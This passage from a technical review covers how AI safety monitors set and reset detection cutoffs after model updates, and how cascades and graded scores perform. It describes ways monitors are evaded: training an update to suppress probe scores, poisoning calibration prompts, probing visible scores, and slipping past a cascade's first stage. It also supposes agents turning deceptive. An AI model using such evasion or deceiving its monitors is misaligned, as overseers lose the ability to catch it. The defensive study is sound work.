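Duan also repaired probes without new labels. The repair runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it. But success meant regaining half of the lost AUROC or returning to an AUROC above 0.70, and neither condition involves a cutoff.

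When Shire and Kim tried the same kind of repair but kept the old cutoff, the AUROC held up but the false positive rate often didn't. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 with another. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to reset its cutoff. For the same reason, Duan's reassuring results on quantization don't establish that a cutoff remains valid afterward.

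Fine-tuning with ordinary adapters harmed the ranking more in Duan's study, where the median fall in AUROC was 0.037, than in Shire and Kim's, where it was about 0.009. The studies used different models, data and training, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences.

### The same model with harder requests

A fixed cutoff can fail even if the model stays the same. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on five open-weight models using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. He set each cutoff to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests, then applied the probes and cutoffs unchanged to new data.

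One new dataset was XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. The probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of these. The main test was harder, with 70 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one topic, with one request for harmful help and one for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

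Resetting the cutoff would have helped only a little. The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the original kind of data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. When Schwarz chose new cutoffs using some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The probes had mostly learned to recognise dangerous topics, which doesn't help much when both requests share a topic. They gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs, but the harmless request from one pair often outscored the harmful request from another. A monitor scores one request at a time against a single cutoff, so the ordering within pairs doesn't help it much.

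Other kinds of probe trained on the same original data made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The remedy for this kind of drift is new training data. On the three models that Schwarz tested, new probes trained on the pairs themselves had an average error of only 4% to 11% on pairs kept out of training.

These false positive rates aren't estimates of what an ordinary chat service would see, because language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz selected them by hand to be hard to tell apart. A company that sells a model to security teams or toxicologists might have much more traffic of this kind, and it wouldn't have discovered the problem by testing on XSTest.

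### Cutoffs with a statistical guarantee

An operator can set a cutoff on a sample of harmless cases and still exceed the intended false positive rate because the sample was unusually easy. Conformal risk control is a way of allowing for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that check a model's output step by step. With scores that rise with suspicion, the method works like this:

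1. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, ε.
2. Collect n harmless runs from the same source as the live ones, and record the highest score at any step of each run.
3. For each possible cutoff, count the number of runs, k, that it would flag.
4. Use the lowest cutoff for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε.

The extra 1 in step 4 counts the next run as a false flag. With 1,000 harmless runs and a limit of 1%, the cutoff can flag up to nine of them, since (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%. With fewer than 99 runs, no cutoff meets the condition, so the monitor can never flag anything. The limit applies to whole runs, not single steps, as in *E-valuator*.

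This guarantee holds on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a cutoff whose true false positive rate is above ε. The high-probability variant limits how often that happens. For each cutoff, the operator calculates an upper bound on the true false positive rate that fails in, say, only 5% of samples, and then takes the lowest cutoff whose bound is within ε. With 1,000 runs, a 1% limit and an exact binomial bound, the cutoff can flag at most four runs instead of nine. The guarantee is stronger, but the monitor misses more harmful runs.

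In tests on maths solutions and harmful conversations, both methods kept false alarms within their limits. Those limits don't control how many real problems the monitor misses. On one set of harmful conversations, the monitor caught nearly everything because its scores came from a model trained on similar data. On another, with scores from a general safety classifier, it caught less than 80% even with loose limits.

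Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, show what happens without such a safety margin. They limited a different error, the share of harmful or relevant cases among those that a classifier lets through or discards, and tried budgets from 5% to 50% on six datasets. They compared three ways to set the cutoff:

| Method | Share of usable cutoffs over budget | Settings with no usable cutoff, out of 282 |
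|---|---|---|
| Trust the score as a probability and set the cutoff equal to the budget | 42% | 32 |
| Choose the most useful cutoff that meets the budget on a calibration set | 52% | 73 |
| Learn Then Test, which also requires statistical evidence that the true rate is within budget | 8% | 129 |

The first method always gives a cutoff, but in 32 settings no test case scored below it. The second method fails about half the time because it picks a cutoff close to the limit, and chance then puts the result on new data above or below that limit. Learn Then Test is similar to the high-probability variant, and in this study it allowed a 10% risk of accepting a bad cutoff. It often returns no cutoff, as happened in 37 of 47 settings with a 5% budget. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on the calibration data needs at least 45 cases below the cutoff to qualify for a 5% budget, and 230 for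 a 1% budget.

### How an update breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that calibration cases and live cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. If you shuffled the two sets of scores together, you couldn't tell from a score which set it came from.

A model update breaks this assumption because the calibration scores come from the old model and the live scores from the new one. A 1% guarantee on the old Mistral model would not have held on the new one, where the real rate was 15%. Running the same harmless prompts through the new model makes the scores comparable again, as long as those prompts still resemble the traffic. More calibration data from the old model would not help, because it would only describe the old scores more precisely.

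Attackers can break the assumption without any update. They choose new requests after learning which ones get through, so later attacks may look very different from the stored ones. A limit on false flags is safer in this respect because it depends only on harmless users, who have no reason to adapt to the monitor.

### What to do after an update

The evidence supports a fairly simple routine for an activation probe:

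1. Before the update, store a set of harmless prompts and a set of labelled harmful prompts for each category of misuse. Scores alone aren't enough, because the new model has to process the prompts again.
2. After the update, run the harmless prompts through the new model and count how many reach the old cutoff.
3. If the rate has moved, reset the cutoff on one part of the harmless prompts and check it on the rest.
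4. Measure how many of the labelled harmful prompts the monitor catches at the new cutoff, separately for each category.
5. If it catches too few, realign or retrain the probe and then set the cutoff again.

In Shire and Kim's first group of tests, resetting the cutoff on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but detection didn't always return to its old level. After the Mistral update, the probe at the new cutoff caught 35% of harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% in the other, down from 71%.

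Detection needs a separate check for each category of harm because the overall figure can hide a drop in one. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to lower the probe's scores for one category. For one of the three categories targeted, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without disturbing the overall AUROC or the estimated false positive rate. Testing on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss every time, but the researchers designed this check after seeing the attacks and didn't test it against attackers who knew about it.

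Measuring a lower false positive rate takes more harmless prompts. Cisco, which sells a product that detects attacks on AI systems, gives a rule of thumb that measuring a false positive rate p to within half its value either way takes 16/p prompts. That means 1,600 prompts for a rate of 1% and 16,000 for 0.1%. The rule works because 16/p prompts produce about 16 false flags on average. A count of 16 has a standard error of about four, so its 95% range is about eight, or half the count, either way.

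Only a trusted group should be able to add to the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the cutoff is near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts take the top ten places and push the cutoff above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, monitors with a cutoff raised this way caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

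### What an equal false positive rate preserves

Cisco resets cutoffs whenever it releases a new version of its detector. A customer may have chosen a setting that blocks about one harmless request in 1,000, and a retrained detector shouldn't raise that rate to one in 200 without warning. Cisco converts each version's raw scores to a common scale based on how rare a score is among harmless requests. A converted score of 0.50 corresponds to the same false positive rate in every version, so customers can leave their settings alone.

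Cisco is a vendor describing its own method, and the public test it reports used credit card payments, not requests to an AI model. Cisco also acknowledges that the method works only while harmless traffic stays fairly constant. The reasoning is still sound, because you can match false positive rates, or limit them, without knowing how common attacks are.

Matching false positive rates preserves the burden of false alarms on users and reviewers, but it can change how much of the property is needed to trigger a flag. Suppose a monitor scores how dangerous a request is, and its cutoff flags 1% of harmless requests. A new customer then brings in thousands of legitimate questions about malware, which score higher than most harmless traffic. To keep the rate at 1%, the operator has to raise the cutoff, and some moderately dangerous requests that the monitor would have flagged last month now go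 through, even though they are just as dangerous.

For the same reason, two detectors at the same false positive rate may flag very different amounts of harm. If a detector for attacks and one for leaked data both give a converted score of 0.50, the two scores are equally rare among harmless requests. The attack and the leak may still differ in how serious they are and how likely they are to be real.

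An operator who wants a flag to indicate the same severity after an update needs a second set of reference cases, which people have rated for severity. If requests with a given rating reached the cutoff before the update but no longer do, the cutoff now corresponds to a different severity. The operator may accept this change to avoid more false flags, but should report it when comparing the number of flags before and after the update.

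### Why live traffic is a poor reference

If an operator sets the cutoff to flag the top 1% of live traffic, the cutoff rises when bad behaviour becomes more common, and the monitor still flags only 1% of cases. Operators may be tempted to set it this way because live traffic is easier to collect than harmless prompts that someone has checked.

Suppose an update makes an agent deceptive in 3% of its runs instead of 0.2%. If the operator resets the cutoff so that it still flags 1% of runs, the number of flags will stay the same and won't reflect the increase in deception. Even if every flag is correct, the monitor will miss two-thirds of the deceptive runs.

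Shire and Kim measured this effect with misuse probes. They set the new cutoff so that it had the same rank in live traffic as the old one. This worked when harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic both before and after the update. When the share rose from 1% to 5%, the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, and when it rose to 25%, they caught less than 7%.

Stored prompts can still be used to set a cutoff for misuse after the model changes, because a request for help with a weapon is still harmful. Deception is harder, since the monitored model produces the behaviour. A stored transcript of an honest run shows what the old model did, and the new model may behave differently on the same task. The operator therefore needs fresh runs from the new model, and someone has to check that those runs are honest before using them to set the cutoff. Otherwise the operator may count the new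 model's deception as normal and raise the cutoff until the monitor ignores it.

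## Deciding between one cutoff and graded risk scores

An operator who resets a cutoff after every update still gets only a yes or no for each case. The underlying score contains more information. The operator could keep the score, respond differently at different score levels, or combine it with another monitor's score.

### What a split discards

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the effect of splitting one of two correlated, normally distributed measurements at its mean. The share of the other measurement's variation that it explains falls to 0.647 of its former value. The correlation is the square root of that share, so it falls to about 80% of its former value. Under typical conditions, the split reduces a study's statistical power as much as discarding 38% of the cases would.

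The loss is greater when the cutoff is far from the mean, as it is in most monitors. If scores follow a bell curve and the operator flags the top 1%, the flags keep only about 27% of the scores' correlation with another bell-curve measurement, such as severity.

Medical data show the same effect. Altman and Royston mention a model of patients with a liver disease that explained 31% more of the variability when it used a blood measurement's original values than when researchers split them at the median. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, also warn that taking the "optimal" cutpoint from the data leads to serious bias. An operator makes this mistake by choosing the cutoff that looks best on a test set and then quoting its error rates from the same test.

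The detail lost by using a cutoff matters to an operator only if the graded score would have led to a different action. For example, an operator has no need to distinguish a poem that scores 0.01 from a recipe that scores 0.03, because both would be handled the same way.

### One score, two actions

In the million-exchange example, the low cutoff is better if a miss is more than about 271 times as bad as a false flag; otherwise the high cutoff is better. But how bad a false flag is depends on how the operator responds to it.

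Suppose a flag only sends the exchange to a second automatic check. A false flag wastes a little computing, so the operator might count a miss as bad as 1,000 false flags. Measured in false flags, the total cost is then about 15,000 at the low cutoff (five misses and 9,999 false flags) and 40,500 at the high one. If a flag instead bans the account for a week, a false flag does real harm, and the operator might count a miss as bad as only 50 wrong bans. The low cutoff then costs about 10,250 and the high one 2,500. The operator should use the low cutoff for the check and the high one for the ban, which gives a response in three steps:

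| Score | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low cutoff | 5 | 989,901 | Answer as usual |
| Between the cutoffs | 35 | 9,499 | Run the second check before answering |
| Above the high cutoff | 60 | about 500 | Ban the account for a week |

If the second check catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it stops about 32 of the 35 harmful exchanges in the middle row and 95 of the harmless ones. The whole system then catches 92 harmful exchanges and acts against about 595 harmless ones. With one cutoff, the operator could catch 95 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, or catch 60 and wrongly flag 500.

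The bans are still a problem because they hit about eight harmless users for every harmful one. The operator could run the second check on the top row too, which would add only 560 exchanges to the 9,534 it already handles. With the same error rates, the check would confirm 54 of the 60 harmful exchanges and wrongly confirm five of the 500 harmless ones. That would avoid 495 wrong bans and miss six correct ones, or about 82 wrong bans avoided per miss. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 50 wrong bans should therefore check first. Confirmed exchanges above the high cutoff would then lead to a ban, and those below it only to a refusal.

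The 1% is probably optimistic for the top row, because a harmless exchange that scores very high on one monitor is likely to score high on another.

### A language model for the middle scores

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade of this kind for Gemini, in which a cheap monitor handles most cases and an expensive one handles the rest. It has two cutoffs on the probe's score, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the score is at or below τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless.
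- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask a prompted language model and use its verdict.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt.

The simplest way to choose the two cutoffs is to put them at equal distances on either side of the probe's single cutoff. The researchers found that setting each one separately works better. Their method starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking, at each step choosing those that add the least error per language model call saved. Some of these moves reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

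With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending Flash a random 8% would have lowered the error only to about 2.59%, so the gain comes from the graded score, which picks out the prompts where the probe is most likely to be wrong. When the cascade sent Flash more prompts than this, the error rose again.

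The size of the gain is uncertain. The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. The researchers also drew the curve of cost against error from test data, which tends to make the best point on the curve look better than it is.

The share of prompts sent on to the language model is also unclear, since an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade. The paper reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing, that figure would mean sending on only about 2% of prompts, if they are of average length, though it may describe a different point on the curve. At any of these shares, more than nine in ten prompts never reach the language model.

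### A second score added to the first

In Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe reads the model's activations as it writes a reply. The probe has no upper cutoff, so every exchange that scores above its one cutoff goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues explain that more false positives are acceptable in the first stage of a cascade because a flag there leads to another check rather than a refusal.

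They ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

The system combines the two scores before it applies the final cutoff. It uses the raw values from before the sigmoid, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45:

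z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the classifier gives two exchanges the same raw value of −3, which means they look harmless. The probe gives the first a value of 2 and the second a value of 5. The combined value is then −0.25 for the first, or a score of 0.44, and 1.4 for the second, or a score of 0.80. With a final cutoff of 0.5, the system would refuse only the second exchange. A system that stored only each monitor's yes-or-no verdict would have to treat the exchanges alike, because both would have a yes from the probe and a no from the classifier.

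Combining scores helps most when the monitors make different mistakes. On a set of attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a Haiku-based classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing a probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than pairing the two classifiers.

An earlier Anthropic cascade used a small language model as its first stage and sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The first stage had to read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the cost. Replacing it with a probe cut the total cost to about an eighth.

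The evidence on safety is weaker. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the production system, compared with five in 569,000 on the earlier cascade. The rate is lower, but one weakness is too few to show that the production system is safer. It also refused slightly more traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.036%.

A cascade can't catch anything that its first stage lets through. In the million-exchange example, the five harmful exchanges below the low cutoff never reach the second check. An attacker therefore needs to fool only the first monitor. Anthropic set the first cutoff of its earlier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, but it could still miss new ones.

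### One severity scale for three policies

A graded score can also help an operator whose policy changes or whose customers have different policies. FlexGuard, a classifier by Ding and colleagues, scores severity from 0 to 100. An operator flags scores of 20 and above under a strict policy, 40 and above under a moderate one, and 60 and above under a loose one. The operator can instead tune the cutoff on a few hundred labelled examples.

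The researchers tested FlexGuard and other classifiers on the same 2,000 prompts under all three policies. They gave GPT-5 and Doubao-1.8, a model from ByteDance, written instructions for each policy. Qwen3Guard outputs a probability that a prompt is unsafe, so they tuned a separate cutoff for each policy. The table shows F1 scores as percentages. The last row is calculated for a monitor that flags every prompt.

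| Classifier | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cutoffs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Doubao-1.8, instructions for each policy | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5, instructions for each policy | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned cutoffs | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 score is nearly as good as FlexGuard's under the strict policy but much worse under the loose one. Part of Qwen3Guard's drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe, which is half under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one. A monitor that caught 85% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones under both policies would have an F1 of 85 under the strict policy and 74 under the loose one, a drop of 11 points. Qwen3Guard dropped 16 points,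 and FlexGuard with tuned cutoffs dropped about six.

FlexGuard had an advantage on the test because its training scores and the test labels both came from the researchers' own severity rules. On public benchmarks with one fixed policy each, it averaged 84.0 for prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard at its loose setting and slightly below another classifier, BingoGuard, at 84.4. So the graded score helped when the policy changed but made little difference when the policy was fixed.

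Training on graded scores helped only when the scores tracked severity. The researchers trained one version on plain safe and unsafe labels, and its average F1 for judging models' responses was 64.6. Another version averaged 58.5 after training on random scores, which were mostly low for safe items and high for unsafe ones but didn't otherwise reflect severity. With scores that a language model had assigned by the severity rules, the average rose to 75.3, and the full training method brought it to 80.3.

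### What makes a score usable

Some monitors give a score that contains little more information than a yes or no. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two kinds of classifier for text and images. One writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while the other, ResponseGuard, computes a probability of harm directly. At their ordinary cutoffs, they judged responses about equally well, with F1 scores of 76.6 for the reasoning classifier and 77.3 for ResponseGuard.

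The reasoning classifier put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff between those values would barely change what it flagged. When Na limited its false positive rate to 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to 80 of 100 harmful replies and to 100 of 1,000 harmless ones. No cutoff can separate these 180 replies because they all have the same score. To reduce the false positive rate from 10% to 1%, the operator would have to act on a random tenth of the flags, which would catch only about eight harmful replies. Storing the value from before the sigmoid might help if rounding caused the ties, but not if the classifier has no information that distinguishes these replies.

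ResponseGuard's scores were much better calibrated. Na grouped the verdicts by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. The average gap was 4.3 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw values by a single constant, reduced the gap to 1.5 points.

Good calibration also lets an operator see which verdicts to send for a second check. ResponseGuard was wrong in 17.2% of cases overall but in only 5.5% of the half where it was most confident. The other half therefore had an error rate of about 29% and contained 84% of all errors. A second check on that half could remove most of the errors if it were substantially more accurate than ResponseGuard.

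A well-calibrated score can still be inaccurate. At a cutoff of 0.5, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na doesn't report its recall at a 1% false positive rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much better it would do at strict cutoffs. An operator would also have to recalibrate the scores for traffic where harmful cases are rare.

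Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that commercial classifiers often return only a yes or a no, without a score. They trained separate models to estimate whether a classifier's verdict was correct, and tested them on kinds of data the models hadn't been trained on. An operator could use such estimates to decide which verdicts to trust.

In tests on three classifiers, the best rankings let an operator keep 37.5% to 52% of verdicts at a 15% error rate, and the rest would need another check. That is a modest result, but the classifiers themselves were right only 58% to 69% of the time on this difficult mix of attacks. An added score can make a weak yes-or-no classifier more useful, but it is no substitute for a good score from the classifier itself.

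### If the action is yes or no anyway

A reply is either sent or withheld, so every graded system here eventually applies a cutoff to its scores. Gemini's cascade has two cutoffs, Anthropic's has one at each stage, and a FlexGuard customer picks one to suit its policy. These systems differ from an ordinary classifier in how many cutoffs they have and how late they apply them.

Waiting can help because more evidence may arrive. Suppose 20 of 50,000 accounts are harmful, so the odds that a given account is harmful are 1 to 2,499. Over a month, one account sends five exchanges that all score just below the high cutoff. If scores in that range are five times as common among harmful accounts as among harmless ones, and the five exchanges are independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 5⁵, or 3,125. The account is then more likely than not to be harmful, but an operator who kept only the verdicts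 at the high cutoff would see five noes.

The exchanges may not be independent, though. A security researcher who asks similar questions every day would also produce five high scores, and the fifth would add almost no evidence beyond the first. A high sum of scores can therefore justify reviewing an account without justifying a ban.

If a monitor's flag can lead to only one action and no further evidence will arrive, a yes-or-no verdict is enough to decide a single case. The operator still needs the score to choose the cutoff and to move it later.

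### False precision

The difference between risk scores of 63 and 67 probably means nothing. The language model that produced FlexGuard's training scores chose the same severity tier as human annotators for about 72% of prompts and 65% of responses, even though each of the five tiers is 20 points wide. Its scores ordered items more reliably across the whole scale, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the human tiers.

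Cohen argued that splitting a crude measure in two keeps the original measurement error and adds another. Cases with the same verdict then differ more from one another than cases with the same score did. Some researchers defend the split as a more honest representation of the measure's limited accuracy, which Cohen called a misconception. If FlexGuard scores are typically off by five points, a prompt that scores 61 could easily belong on the other side of a cutoff at 60. Someone who sees only "unsafe" would need the score to know that this verdict is doubtful.

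Cohen's argument is about the information in the data, but people can still misread a graded score. A reviewer may take an uncalibrated 0.9 to mean a 90% chance. The operator can avoid this by showing a few broad bands with measured results, such as "nine of the last 1,000 flags in this band were real". This keeps most of the useful detail without suggesting that the difference between 0.63 and 0.67 is meaningful.

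### Fixed lines under pressure

Altman and Royston accept that doctors find it helpful to label a patient as hypertensive or not. A published cutoff lets patients check a diagnosis and lets two doctors reach the same diagnosis. The operator of a monitor gains similar advantages, because users can learn what to expect and an auditor can rerun stored cases to confirm that the operator followed its own rule.

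These advantages come from fixing the rule in advance, which is possible with two cutoffs as well as one. The American guideline on blood pressure did this by setting one cutoff for diagnosis and using a patient's risk of heart disease to help decide on drugs. Gemini's cascade is also a fixed rule. Kramár and colleagues considered switching at random between different pairs of cutoffs, which can help an operator meet an exact budget. They note that a fixed pair is easier to implement, debug and reason about. Random switching would also let an attacker resend the same request until it got a lenient pair.

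Graded scores are riskier when people decide case by case what a score means. Suppose a company's monitor flags 1.2% of audited runs as deceptive a week before a big launch. If the company has promised only to "take the scores into account", a manager can argue that most of the flagged runs scored just above the threshold for flagging and that the average has hardly changed. Each argument might be reasonable, but the company probably wouldn't hear them if the result had favored launching. If the company has instead promised to pause the deployment when the monitor flags more than 1% of runs, the manager has to ask for an exception or a new limit, which leaves a record of who asked.

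People can still dispute the measurement when the limit is fixed. The same manager could ask for a second audit or question whether the disputed runs were deceptive, and relabelling a few of them might bring the result below 1%. The company would therefore also need to fix the test set, the labelling rules and the number of attempts.

It is hard to say how much a fixed cutoff protects a decision from pressure. The blood-pressure guideline shows that medicine can combine a public cutoff with graded treatment, but it doesn't show that doctors under pressure follow a cutoff more often than they would a graded score. The studies of Gemini's and Anthropic's cascades measured errors and costs, not how staff behave when a flag is inconvenient. There is still a good argument for fixed cutoffs when the people who apply the rule would gain from interpreting it leniently.

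Graded scores can also help attackers who can see them. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.95 to 0.88 after rewording a request knows to continue in that direction, while two refusals would not show whether the rewording had helped. Ding and colleagues warn that people could probe a classifier's boundaries to evade it, and recommend limiting how fast users can send requests and watching for systematic probing. An operator can avoid much of this problem by keeping the scores internal.

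### Tired reviewers and borrowed judgments

More steps can mean more work for people. In the million-exchange example, 9,534 exchanges fall between the two cutoffs, and only 35 of them are harmful. At five minutes each, reviewers would need about 795 hours to read them all. Axelsson's evidence from power stations and ships suggests that people stop trusting alarms long before the alarms become this unreliable. Gemini and Anthropic both handle the middle scores with software, which doesn't get tired. If an operator has only human reviewers, a wide middle band could be worse than a single strict cutoff.

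Reviewers may also accept a monitor's number without thinking about the case. The annotation of FlexGuard's test set offers a little evidence on this from content moderation. A language model suggested a category and severity tier for each item, with reasons, and professional annotators then checked and corrected the suggestions. Their speed rose from about 25 items an hour to 90. The speedup could come from less typing, less thinking or both.

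The annotators' labels matched the model's suggestions for only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, so they didn't simply approve everything. The paper reports the same two figures for 1,000 other items that people labeled from scratch. If both pairs of figures are right, the suggestions had no visible influence on the annotators. But results on different items are unlikely to match to a tenth of a point, and the paper may have reported one measurement twice.

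An operator can run its own test by hiding the score from a random half of the reviewers. If reviewers who see the score confirm many more high-scoring flags than those who don't, and later checks show that the extra confirmations are wrong, showing the score is making reviews less accurate. The operator could then ask reviewers to record a judgment before they see the score, or use the score only to decide which cases they read first. Switching to yes-or-no flags wouldn't necessarily help, because reviewers can defer to an "unsafe" label just as easily as to a score of 0.93.

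### When one cutoff is better

Using separate cutoffs for two actions complicates the system, and it helps only if the actions differ enough in how bad a miss is relative to a false flag. In the million-exchange example, the low cutoff is better whenever a miss is as bad as more than 271 false flags. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false flags for one action and 400 for another should therefore use the low cutoff for both.

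A middle step can also be too slow to use. Na's reasoning classifier took about ten seconds to return a result, while ResponseGuard took less than a tenth of a second. An operator who wants to stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing it can check every sentence with a fast monitor, but can't wait ten seconds for each one. If no fast second check is available, a single cutoff is the practical choice.

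Each cutoff also needs its own evidence. A company with 14 clean models to calibrate a backdoor scanner can barely estimate one false positive rate, and two cutoffs based on the same 14 scores might differ only by chance. The company would do better to set one cutoff and test every flagged model by other means. A yes-or-no verdict also makes sense for a monitor whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1, and for a rule that depends on whether a request names a chemical on a fixed list.

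A single cutoff is also better for a promise that will be expensive to keep, such as pausing a deployment. The company can choose the limit calmly, publish it and say who may change it. It should still store the scores, because investigators will need them to tell whether a result just over the limit came from many borderline runs or a few very serious ones.
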